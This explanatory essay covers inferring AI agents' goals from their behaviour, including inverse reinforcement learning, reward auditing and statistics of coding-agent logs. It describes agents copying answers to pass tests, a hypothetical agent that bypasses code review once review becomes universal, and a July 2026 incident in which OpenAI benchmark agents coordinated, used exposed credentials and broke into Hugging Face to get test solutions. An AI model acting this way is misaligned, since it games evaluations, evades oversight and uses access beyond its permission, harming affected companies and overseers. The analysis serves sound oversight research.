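The best policy is still to go to B and stay, though someone who read only the shaped rewards would probably guess that the agent likes to leave B, since leaving gives 5 and arriving gives −3.5. An agent that starts in B and stays there receives 1.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15. If it leaves and remains in A, it receives 5 and then nothing. If it goes back and forth, its total is only about 9.7, because each return to B gives −3.5. For an agent that starts in A, going to B and staying gives a total of −3.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 10, compared with 0 for remaining in A.

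This works because the added terms cancel along any path. The agent gains γΦ(*s′*) when it enters state *s′* and loses Φ(*s′*) one step later, which discounting reduces to γΦ(*s′*). Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every path from that state. In the example, every path from B gains 5 and every path from A gains nothing, so the ranking of paths from each state doesn't change.

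Shaping also makes instrumental goals harder to distinguish from final ones. With a positive potential on the state "tests pass", the agent receives a bonus for reaching that state and loses it afterwards. An agent with this reward acts exactly like one that cares only about what the passing tests lead to.

### What each kind of evidence cannot detect

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to a reward cannot be detected from various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. A reward is partially identifiable when the data rule out some candidates but leave several that fit equally well.

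Even if the observer sees every optimal action in every state, the reward could be any function that makes those same actions optimal. In the two-state example, the reward in B could be 1 per step or 100. The reward for staying in A could be 0.5, since B would still be better.

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that always acts optimally. A Boltzmann-rational agent usually takes the best action, and it takes a worse one less often the more reward it would lose. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward from taking that action and then acting optimally, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. With the original reward, staying in B is worth 10, and leaving and coming straight back is worth 9. If β is 1, this gap of 1 means the agent stays 73% of the time. If B gave a reward of 3 per step,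 the gap would be 3 and the agent would stay 95% of the time. If staying in A gave a reward of 0.5, the agent would move from A to B only 62% of the time instead of 73%. An observer who knows β can therefore tell these rewards apart. But the observer still can't detect potential shaping, because with the shaped reward the two values in B are 15 and 14, and the gap is again 1.

People can also compare whole trajectories and say which is better, and these comparisons are commonly used to train language models. Skalse and colleagues find that how much the comparisons reveal about the goal depends on what people compare and on the mistakes they make.

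| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| Choice frequencies of a Boltzmann-rational agent, with β known | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential for every starting state, and any change to steps that no run can reach |
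| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Only changes to impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible steps, multiplying all rewards by a positive number and, in some environments, more |

Fragments of runs are so informative because they can be as short as one step. A judge with the original reward prefers the step from A to B over the step from B to A, and a judge with the shaped reward prefers the opposite. Comparing complete runs from A would not distinguish the two rewards, because each run has the same total under both.

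Noisy comparisons tell an observer more than perfect ones. A judge who never errs picks the better fragment every time, whether it is better by a little or a lot. If the judge errs more often on close calls, the observer can also infer the size of the difference from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on seeing each comparison many times.

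An agent's log records its choices but no comparisons between fragments of behaviour, so reviewers usually have one of the weaker kinds of evidence about its goal. They also see only the states the agent visited. If the agent is optimal, the rewards in other states could be almost anything, as long as they would not make those states worth visiting.

### When the observer is wrong about how the agent chooses

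All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. An agent that stays in B 95% of the time may earn 3 per step there and have a β of 1, or earn 1 per step and have a β of 3. An observer who assumes the wrong β will therefore misjudge how strongly the agent prefers B.

An observer's model of an agent is nearly always misspecified, meaning that it differs from how the agent really chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. For the standard models, they derive exact conditions for how far the agent may depart from the model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues,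 in which wrong models of the chooser led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. Freedman and colleagues found that being wrong about the agent's options can be catastrophic. That mistake is easy to make with an AI agent. If the harness gives the agent no way to ask the user a question and the reviewer doesn't know this, the agent's guesses look like a preference for guessing.

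Assuming the wrong discount factor causes a similar error. In an earlier example, an agent with γ = 0.9 copied the answers for a reward of 10 after 5 steps instead of making a proper repair for a reward of 20 after 25 steps. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.99 would conclude that the agent values a repair at no more than about 12.2, rather than the true 20, because at any higher value the agent would have chosen the repair.

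Some agents have no fixed discount factor. A hyperbolic discounter, for example, multiplies a reward *t* steps away by 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is a constant. Many behavioural studies find that this describes people and other animals better than exponential discounting (γᵗ) does. Under hyperbolic discounting, preferences can reverse as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow have a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. At the start, with *k* = 1, the value of buying a membership and then exercising is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers this plan to going home. Once it has bought the membership, the value of exercising is −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it now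 prefers to go home.

What the agent does depends on how it handles the reversal. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership without foreseeing its change of mind, then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and never buys the membership. All three have the same reward and discounting. An observer who took the naïve agent for a consistent planner would have to conclude that it wanted the membership for its own sake.

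Skalse and Abate prove that watching for longer can't remove this ambiguity. They consider noisy versions of these three agents in nearly any environment where every run ends. For any true reward, another reward produces the same observed behaviour but a different best policy for an agent with discount factor γ. The only exception is when the observed agent's discounting over the first step equals γ. So even an observer who knows exactly how the agent discounts may be unable to predict what it would do if it were more patient.

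The evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from living creatures, so whether any of this describes language models is an open question. But a reviewer still faces the gym problem when an agent writes a careful test plan and then skips the tests. The agent may have meant to run them and then found finishing early more attractive, or it may have written the plan for show.

### Goals and rationality

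*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that one cannot infer both an agent's goal and how it chooses from the same behaviour without further assumptions. This is a problem if inferring the goal requires knowing how the agent chooses. The paper is about machines that learn what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

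They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner *p*, a rule that takes in a reward and puts out a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if *p*(R) = π. Every reward belongs to some compatible pair, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and puts out π. At least four explanations therefore fit the copying agent:

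- It wants the visible tests to pass and is good at getting what it wants.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these actions whatever the reward is.
- It values each action that it takes for its own sake, and always picks the one that pays most at once.
- It wants the visible tests to fail and is perfectly bad at getting what it wants, so it always does the opposite of what would help.

These explanations predict the same action in every situation, including any test a researcher might devise. This makes the problem worse than potential shaping, which other evidence can sometimes reveal.

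Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not rule out the last three explanations, although most people would reject them as contrived by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler explanation. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, a few extra lines of code apply its planner to its reward and give the policy π. A few more define a new reward, which is 1 for whatever π would do and 0 for anything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This contrived pair fits the behaviour perfectly and is only slightly longer than the simplest pair, whatever the simplest pair is. The explanation in which the agent wants nothing takes just as little extra code.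 Putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner turns the sensible explanation into the one in which the agent is perfectly bad.

So a preference for simplicity cannot rule out the contrived explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is much more complex than the contrived ones, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. Their reasons are qualitative. A sensible account of a person must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also differ between cultures and even within one person, and philosophers have long searched for a simple theory without success.

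The impossibility result holds for any programming language in which those few extra lines are short. The conjecture is less certain, especially for machines. A chess program that searches for winning moves has a short and sensible explanation, and none of the reasons about human bias apply to it. Language models learn from human text and make many strange errors, so they may well be more like people in this respect. Even for the chess program, though, the explanation that its goal is to lose and it always picks the worst move for that goal is only two minus signs longer.

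### How far the replies help

Explanations that make identical predictions can seem interchangeable. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the Occam's razor paper, accepts that if no data could ever distinguish two physical theories, it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. A reviewer who only wants to predict an agent can treat its possible goals the same way. This fits the modest definition of a goal as a simple description that predicts behaviour in many contexts. Under that definition, "it wants the tests to pass" is better than rival descriptions with the same predictions because it is easier to use.

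Choosing the wrong explanation matters once somebody acts on it. A machine designed to help a person will work against them if it wrongly infers that they have the opposite goal and always choose the worst action for achieving it. Reviewers have a similar problem when they must decide whether an agent sabotaged a task, which combines a bad goal with competent planning, or had a good goal and bungled the task through poor planning. If both explanations predict the same actions in every situation, more observation will not distinguish them.

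Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is to add what they call normative assumptions, which concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share many of these assumptions, because people constantly judge what others want and how irrational they are, and often agree. Even a weak assumption can rule out many explanations of an agent's behaviour. If we assume that agents are usually better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the perfectly bad agent. If we also assume that skill at one task carries over to similar tasks, an agent that has repaired ten leap-year faults is unlikely to have bungled the eleventh through lack of skill.

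For AI agents, reviewers can base such assumptions on more than behaviour. They may have the instructions and the reward that the developer used in training, though what guides the agent can differ from both. They may also be able to look inside the model, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker player, Alice. She calls with a strong hand while her opponent, Bob, is betting very confidently. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. She makes the same call in both cases, but uses a different algorithm. Reading the algorithm helps only if reviewers know what its parts represent, since a variable named "chance of winning" might stand for something else. This is harder to work out for a neural network, because its parts have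 no names.

A different reply is to observe the agent in more than one environment. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh (2016) divide the ambiguity about the reward into two kinds. One kind is harmless, as when one reward is another multiplied by a positive number. Observing optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments can remove the other kind. Skalse and Abate (2024) also credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with showing that demonstrations from several environments narrow the set of possible rewards.

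In the two-state example, changing how the environment responds to actions, with γ kept at 0.9, does not separate the original reward from the shaped one, because potential shaping preserves the best policy in every environment. But it can separate them if, as Cao and colleagues assume, a reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on where the step leads. The agent in A then receives its 1 or its −3.5 for trying to move, whether or not it reaches B. If every attempt succeeds, both agents move. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the agent with the original reward keeps trying, because each attempt earns 1, while the agent with the shaped reward stays in A, because it would lose 3.5 each time for a small chance of reaching B.

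Changing the discount factor distinguishes the two agents without that assumption. With γ = 0.5, the agent with the original reward still goes to B and stays. For the agent with the shaped reward, staying in B is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3, while leaving and remaining in A is worth 5, so it leaves and doesn't come back. A researcher can't simply set a language model's discount factor, but can make an honest repair take longer and see whether the agent gives it up. Many controlled tests of a suspected goal use this reasoning.

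Varying the environment or the discount factor narrows down the reward function only if we already know how the agent plans. An agent that maximises a reward function behaves the same in every environment as one that has the negated reward function and always minimises it, so we still need normative assumptions to tell them apart.

Finally, one may not need a unique reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, someone who only wants a policy that is optimal in the environment where they collected the data can use either the original reward or the shaped one. Abbeel and Ng's learner similarly doesn't need to identify a unique reward.

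Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour now can lead to different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose a coding agent can publish its work through the company's system, which sends half of all changes to a human reviewer and lets the other half straight through. One possible reward gives 5 for publishing either way. Another gives 10 if nobody reviews the change and 0 if somebody does. Publishing through the system is therefore worth 5 on average under both. If bypassing the system is worth 3 under both, an agent with either reward will use the system, and no record of its choices can show which reward it has. If the company then decides to review every change, using the system is still worth 5 under the first reward but 0 under the second, so an agent with the second reward starts to bypass it.

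Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the new environment responds differently to an action, the reward inferred from the old environment may give that action any value in the new one. The proof depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of a step, as in the example, and stricter assumptions about rewards would weaken the result. But safety reviewers mostly ask what an agent will do with more access or less oversight, and both change how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

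### Auditing a language model's reward

Some researchers have begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) measure how ambiguous the reward is by estimating a probability distribution over rewards, whereas most earlier methods return a single best guess. A wide distribution means that many rewards would explain the model's behaviour about equally well.

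They tested this on models whose training reward they knew. They trained copies of open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they collected a short continuation from the original model and one from the trained copy. The auditing method assumes that the trained copy's text is the preferred one, and that the probability of preferring it depends on the difference between the two rewards through the same S-shaped curve that describes a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options. It models the reward as a weighted sum of features taken from the language model. It then uses the pairs to estimate which weights are plausible, in five rounds that each start from the result of the last.

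The average inferred reward ranked the trained copy's text above the original's in 75% of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama and in 77% for the 8-billion version. On a separate test with helpfulness as the training reward, both models scored about 73%. These results are respectable, but about a quarter of the pairs were still ranked the wrong way round.

Running five rounds instead of one barely changed this accuracy, which went from 76.0% to 75.2% on the smaller Llama. But the distribution over rewards became far narrower. The logarithm of its volume, as Bou and colleagues measure it, fell from −196 to −897. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have thought the two results equally good.

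When Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the reward inferred after the first of five rounds, it learned to score well without writing sensible text. It avoided toxic words by breaking off or producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. A reward can therefore describe existing behaviour reasonably well and still fail badly when a model is trained on it.

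An auditor could also use the width of the distribution, which measures uncertainty about the reward, to flag cases where the inferred goal shouldn't be trusted. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested how well different signals identified the affected outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an ordinary toxicity score scored about 0.55 to 0.58, the average inferred reward about 0.63 to 0.70, and the uncertainty about the reward 0.86 to 0.88.

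Bou and colleagues describe their method as a way to verify what language models are really trying to achieve, which goes further than their evidence. A narrow distribution means that few of the candidate rewards remain plausible given the data, and the candidates are all weighted sums of fixed features. If the true objective is not among them, the distribution can still narrow around a wrong answer. Before seeing any data, the researchers also make a normative assumption about how the model chooses. That is reasonable here, because they trained the models themselves and could check the result against the true reward. They acknowledge the limits of using fixed features, treating a classifier as the standard of truth, and studying small and medium-sized models.

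Each test also used a single text of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words), with no later steps to plan for. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may take a step it would otherwise avoid because it leads to a benefit much later, and its reviewer must distinguish what the agent values from what it only tolerates to get it.

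## How pooling tasks, tools and models distorts comparison

Bou and colleagues could fairly compare a trained model with its original because both had answered the same prompts. Most comparisons of agents lack that control. One agent may get mostly quick fixes and another mostly hard bugs, each in a harness with its own tools. A pooled statistic then mixes the effects of the tasks and the harness with differences in the agents' own behavior.

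### When the mix of tasks reverses a comparison

Suppose a company compares how careful two coding agents are by measuring how often each runs the tests before finishing. Agent A has had mostly easy tasks and agent B mostly hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A ran the tests | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| Agent B ran the tests | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

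B is more careful than A on both easy and hard tasks, but it looks careless overall because both agents test less on hard tasks and B had four times as many of them. Each agent's overall rate is an average of its easy and hard rates, weighted by how many tasks of each kind it had. If each agent had 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, A's overall rate would be 60% and B's would be 67.5%. B would also have the higher rate on any other mix, as long as both agents had the same one.

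Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Blyth named it after Edward H. Simpson in 1972. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) has a medical example with real counts. One treatment succeeded in 93% of cases in one study (81 of 87) and 73% in another (192 of 263). A rival treatment did worse in both studies, succeeding in 87% of cases in the first (234 of 270) and 69% in the second (55 of 80). When the two studies are pooled, the rival appears better, with a success rate of 83% against 78%.

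Splitting the data can correct for pooling, but the analyst has to choose the right groups. Task difficulty is a good choice because it affects what the agent does and is fixed before the agent starts. Grouping runs by something the agent caused can create a new distortion. For example, an analyst might compare how often two agents fix a bug after a test fails. An agent that makes careless slips will cause many test failures that are easy to fix, so it may look better at repairs than an agent whose few failures are all difficult.

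The analyst also needs a label that accurately reflects task difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. No agent solved any of 12 tasks that each needed at most ten changed lines in a single file and that human annotators expected to take less than an hour each.

### Run length and retries

Agents work longer and retry more when the task is hard, so a long run can be mistaken for persistence, and repeated attempts at a blocked action can be mistaken for evasion.

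Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were longer on average than successful ones for all 19 of their agents, by 14% to 112%. Every agent also took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved, so its failures may have been long because the tasks were hard. On 416 tasks, some agents succeeded and others failed. Comparing runs within each of these tasks reversed the result, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6.

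Comparing successes and failures within a task can also mislead, because they come from different agents, and stronger agents may simply take more steps. Testing whether working longer helps would require many runs of the same agent on the same task, but this dataset has only one run per agent on each task.

Even a pattern found in many agents can be caused by differences in task difficulty. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, analysed 64,380 runs from 126 configurations, each a pairing of a model with a harness. Shorter runs were associated with success in at least 88% of the configurations they could measure. But they compared each configuration's runs across different tasks, so difficulty could have produced the same pattern in nearly all of them.

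Error rate had no consistent relationship with success. Successful runs had a lower error rate in 47 configurations and a higher one in 48. Ma and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a long series of steps after an error depends on the harness. The agent may be stuck if the harness lets it explore at length, but it may be working steadily towards a repair if the harness is built around short cycles of editing and testing.

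Retry counts depend on the difficulty of the task even when the agent's strategy is fixed. Suppose an agent repeats a command until it works. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the agent averages one retry; at 10%, it averages nine. Nine retries are therefore stronger evidence about the command's reliability than about the agent's determination. Before calling retries evasion, a reviewer should check whether the agent knew the action was forbidden and whether it changed its method to get past a block.

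### What one tool call can cover

The categories in a tally can mislead even when the tasks are comparable. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent logs from the University of Washington, covers 665,453 model calls by Claude Code and Codex. It sorts the agents' tool calls into six categories. Running commands accounts for 73.4% of the tool calls, writing or editing files for 10.4%, and reading or searching files for 9.3%.

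An agent can execute a command to read a file, run tests, delete a folder or upload data to a server. The largest category therefore includes some of the most harmless and some of the most dangerous things an agent can do, and the 9.3% for reading leaves out every file that an agent read through a command. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) write in *TraceLab* that they removed the text of tool inputs and outputs to protect users' privacy, so the public data can't be used to separate these cases. This is reasonable for their purpose of helping companies run such models efficiently, but it makes the data unsuitable for judging what goal an agent was pursuing.

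Tool names make comparisons between products harder still. In SyFI TraceLab, the three most common tools in Claude Code are Bash, which executes commands (159,000 calls), Read (64,000) and Edit (37,000). In Codex they are exec_command (252,000), write_stdin (76,000) and exec (47,000), none of which is a dedicated reading tool. Calculating reads per edit from tool names alone would make Claude Code appear to read far more than Codex, regardless of how much each agent actually read. Codex also often uses write_stdin to wait for an earlier command to finish, so an agent that is only waiting can look as if it is repeating itself.

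Tallies also depend on whether they count calls or time. Calls that last over a minute make up 3.4% of all calls but 83.6% of the total time spent in tools. Neither figure measures how much an action matters to the agent, since a slow test suite takes as long for an agent that ignores the result.

A few long sessions can also dominate a pooled count. In the earlier, smaller dataset that Zhu and colleagues describe, the median session had 25 tool calls and the mean was 101. One session with 2,500 calls would count as much as 100 sessions with 25 calls each. If the agent read carefully in the 100 short sessions and hardly at all in the long one, the pooled rate would make it look about half as careful as it usually is.

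### The harness and its settings

The same model can produce very different counts in different harnesses. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 used a built-in reading tool for 90.5% of its file reads in Claude Code, but for only 5.5% in a generic harness where agents work mostly through commands. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that adding helper agents to a harness to handle specific parts of a task raised tool calls by 116% for Qwen3.7-Max and 73% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

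Changing the harness can even make a model seem to have a different temperament. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested the model GLM on the same cases in two harnesses. In the first, GLM failed by acting too early in 66% of runs and by never acting in 1%. In the second, it failed by acting too early in 29% and by never acting in 37%. The overall failure rate hardly changed, but a reviewer might call GLM rash after seeing only the first set of results, or timid after seeing only the second.

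*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng et al., 2026) compared how much of an agent's activity went into searching, editing, testing and so on. Changing the harness altered this distribution at least 59 times as much as further training did. The ratio is so large partly because the training had little effect overall, raising the share of solved tasks by less than one percentage point. The model was also small and solved fewer than 10% of the tasks even in its best harness.

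Success seems to depend less on the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and found that changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. There were exceptions, but their direction depended on the model. The OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Liu and Han recommend reporting any difference between harnesses next to the difference between two identical runs.

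Researchers disagree about whether the harness or the model matters more, partly because they measure different things. Ma and colleagues found that the harness accounted for 64% of the variation between configurations in how well run length predicts success, while the model family accounted for 10%. But there were so many harnesses, and so few configurations of each, that randomly shuffled harness labels accounted for about a third of the variation in a typical measure. Mehtiyev and Assunção looked mainly at which tasks agents solve and concluded that the model matters more. Agents that shared one of the newer Claude models had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, whatever the harness.

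Settings within one harness also affect an agent's action statistics. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at four levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, its average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4. The share of runs in which it inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%, while the number of test runs stayed about the same. A reviewer who didn't know the effort setting had changed could easily conclude that the model had become more conscientious.

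Badertdinov and Golubev's data also suggest that Anthropic's cut in default effort would explain only a modest part of the fall in reads per edit that benvanik measured in Claude Code, from 6.6 to 2.0. In their data, going from the highest effort to the lowest reduces exploring and reading actions per edit from about 3.3 to 2.7. The comparison is rough because the model and tasks are different and their category is broader than file reads.

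### Equal success, different work

Badertdinov and Golubev's main question was whether agents that solve equally many tasks also work in the same way. They had 143,209 trajectories from 125 configurations on real programming problems. From these they took every pair of agents that used the same harness with different models, shared at least 50 tasks and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. This gave 60 pairs, which they compared on six measures:

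- the total number of actions
- the share of actions spent exploring, searching and reading
- the number of changes to files other than tests
- the number of test runs
- the number of times the agent repeated a failed command straight away
- the number of actions after the last productive step, meaning a change to a non-test file or a passing test

All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three. To find out how often such differences arise by chance, Badertdinov and Golubev randomly divided each agent's runs into halves and compared them. The halves differed on at least one measure 30.5% of the time, on at least two 6.4% of the time, and on at least three only 0.8% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the differences within the 60 pairs.

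On one task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded in all five attempts. Opus averaged 67.2 actions, 25.4 of them exploring or reading, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.6, with 4.6 exploring or reading. These counts don't show how much code each model read, because one action can return much more text than another. In the excerpts, one GPT-5.6 Sol command printed up to 800 lines of a file, while Opus limited a search to its first 20 matches. Both models inspected their changes about five times per run.

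Badertdinov and Golubev state most of the study's limits. Two agents with equal solve rates may have solved different tasks, so difficulty could still explain some of the differences between them. A rule-based program labelled the actions, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement. They matched a consensus of six AI models on 82.4% of the main action types but only 68.8% of the types of file change. All the Python and multilingual tasks come from one benchmark, which the models may recognise as a test. The analysis also leaves out the agents' reasoning.

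Badertdinov and Golubev treat an agent's profile as a low-level signature, not as evidence of its higher-level strategy. They depart from this slightly when they call Opus's extra checks in another case cautious. Opus did check more, but the counts would be the same if training had simply rewarded checking.

### What remains after adjusting for task and harness

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of models from those of tasks and harnesses. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks. Removing unsuitable runs and keeping at most 30 for each combination of model, task type and harness left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models in 50 harnesses.

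An AI model labelled each step with behaviours such as planning, reasoning or executing. Zhao and colleagues used the labels to calculate 211 features of each run, including how often each behaviour occurred, which behaviour tended to follow which, and how early or late each came. The last two keep some of the order of events, which a simple tally would lose. They also added 107 features of the agent's language, such as its use of "we" or negations.

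For each feature, they then fitted the equation

feature = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

and subtracted the task and harness effects. The model effect has to be in the equation, because a harness used mostly by one model would otherwise absorb that model's habits. An adjustment of this kind, with easy and hard as the task types, would put agent B ahead of agent A in the earlier example.

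Of the 318 features, 179 were stable across a model's runs on the same type of task. Of those, 118 also ranked models fairly consistently across types of task, and 79 of these differed enough between models to be useful. Many of the 79 were correlated, so Zhao and colleagues summarised them as six traits.

| Trait | What a high-scoring model does | Examples of high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step almost every time | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 |
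| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Energetic | Narrates its checking, with words such as "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 |

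To test these results, Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different type of task each time. The planful and deliberate traits reappeared almost unchanged in every run, while the absolutist trait was the least stable.

The adjustment distinguishes only 12 broad types of task, such as software engineering and dialogue, so a model that happened to get harder problems within a type would still look different. The equation also assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount, which Liu and Han's results for OpenCode contradict, at least for success rates.

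The labels are another weakness. On a sample of 56 steps, the labelling model's agreement with a human annotator was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the labels on which the planful and deliberate traits are based. Random errors would tend to hide differences between models, but the labelling model may also make systematic errors by responding to writing style. A model that announces its plans may then score as more planful than one that plans without saying so.

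### Habits and goals

Even so, there is good evidence that aggregates can describe how an agent tends to work. Badertdinov and Golubev built a profile of each of 111 configurations from one set of code repositories and looked for the closest match among profiles built from another set. The closest match was the same configuration 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. They acknowledge that differences in the tasks may have helped, but the accuracy was about the same when they restricted the search to a single harness.

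Some rankings also stay the same when models are compared only on tasks they have all solved. *AgentLens* (2026) scores how well eight models work on the tasks they pass. A weak model might score well by passing only easy tasks, so the paper repeats the comparison on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved at least once. The models ranked in exactly the same order.

However, a tendency across many runs is a poor guide to any single run. In Zhao and colleagues' data, only about a quarter of the remaining variation in how much an agent plans is between models, and the rest is between runs of the same model.

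A habit also doesn't identify a goal. If an agent tests often, its goal may be a working program or only passing tests. A high score for "responsible" means that a model writes politely and addresses the reader, but it could do both while deleting the reader's files.

Knowing an agent's habits helps a reviewer decide which logs to read. If an agent inspects its changes in two-thirds of its runs, one run without an inspection is unremarkable, but twenty in a row would be very unlikely by chance. The reviewer should then check whether somebody has lowered the effort setting before reading those runs.

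## How activity counts mistake a means for the end: the Hugging Face attack

An accurate count that compares similar things can still mislead about what agents want, because it mostly measures where their effort went. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the height of the attack, most of the messages the agents sent each other were about the attack. But the best evidence suggests that the break-in was a means to something else, and that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test.

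### The attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

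Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task realised that other agents were using the same internal software repository, and left a message there asking them for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

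On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it found a way to make the company's servers disclose private files. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help with the attack, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the messages and files on the board at that point concerned the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. Someone with only these two figures would reasonably conclude that the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face, and would probably guess they were after something valuable stored there.

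### What Hugging Face could infer from its logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events. From these, the company worked out how the intruder got in and which credentials it touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model the system used and did not state a motive.

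On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. This helped show who had broken in, but not why. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and that all the evidence suggested they were fixated on finding a solution for ExploitGym.

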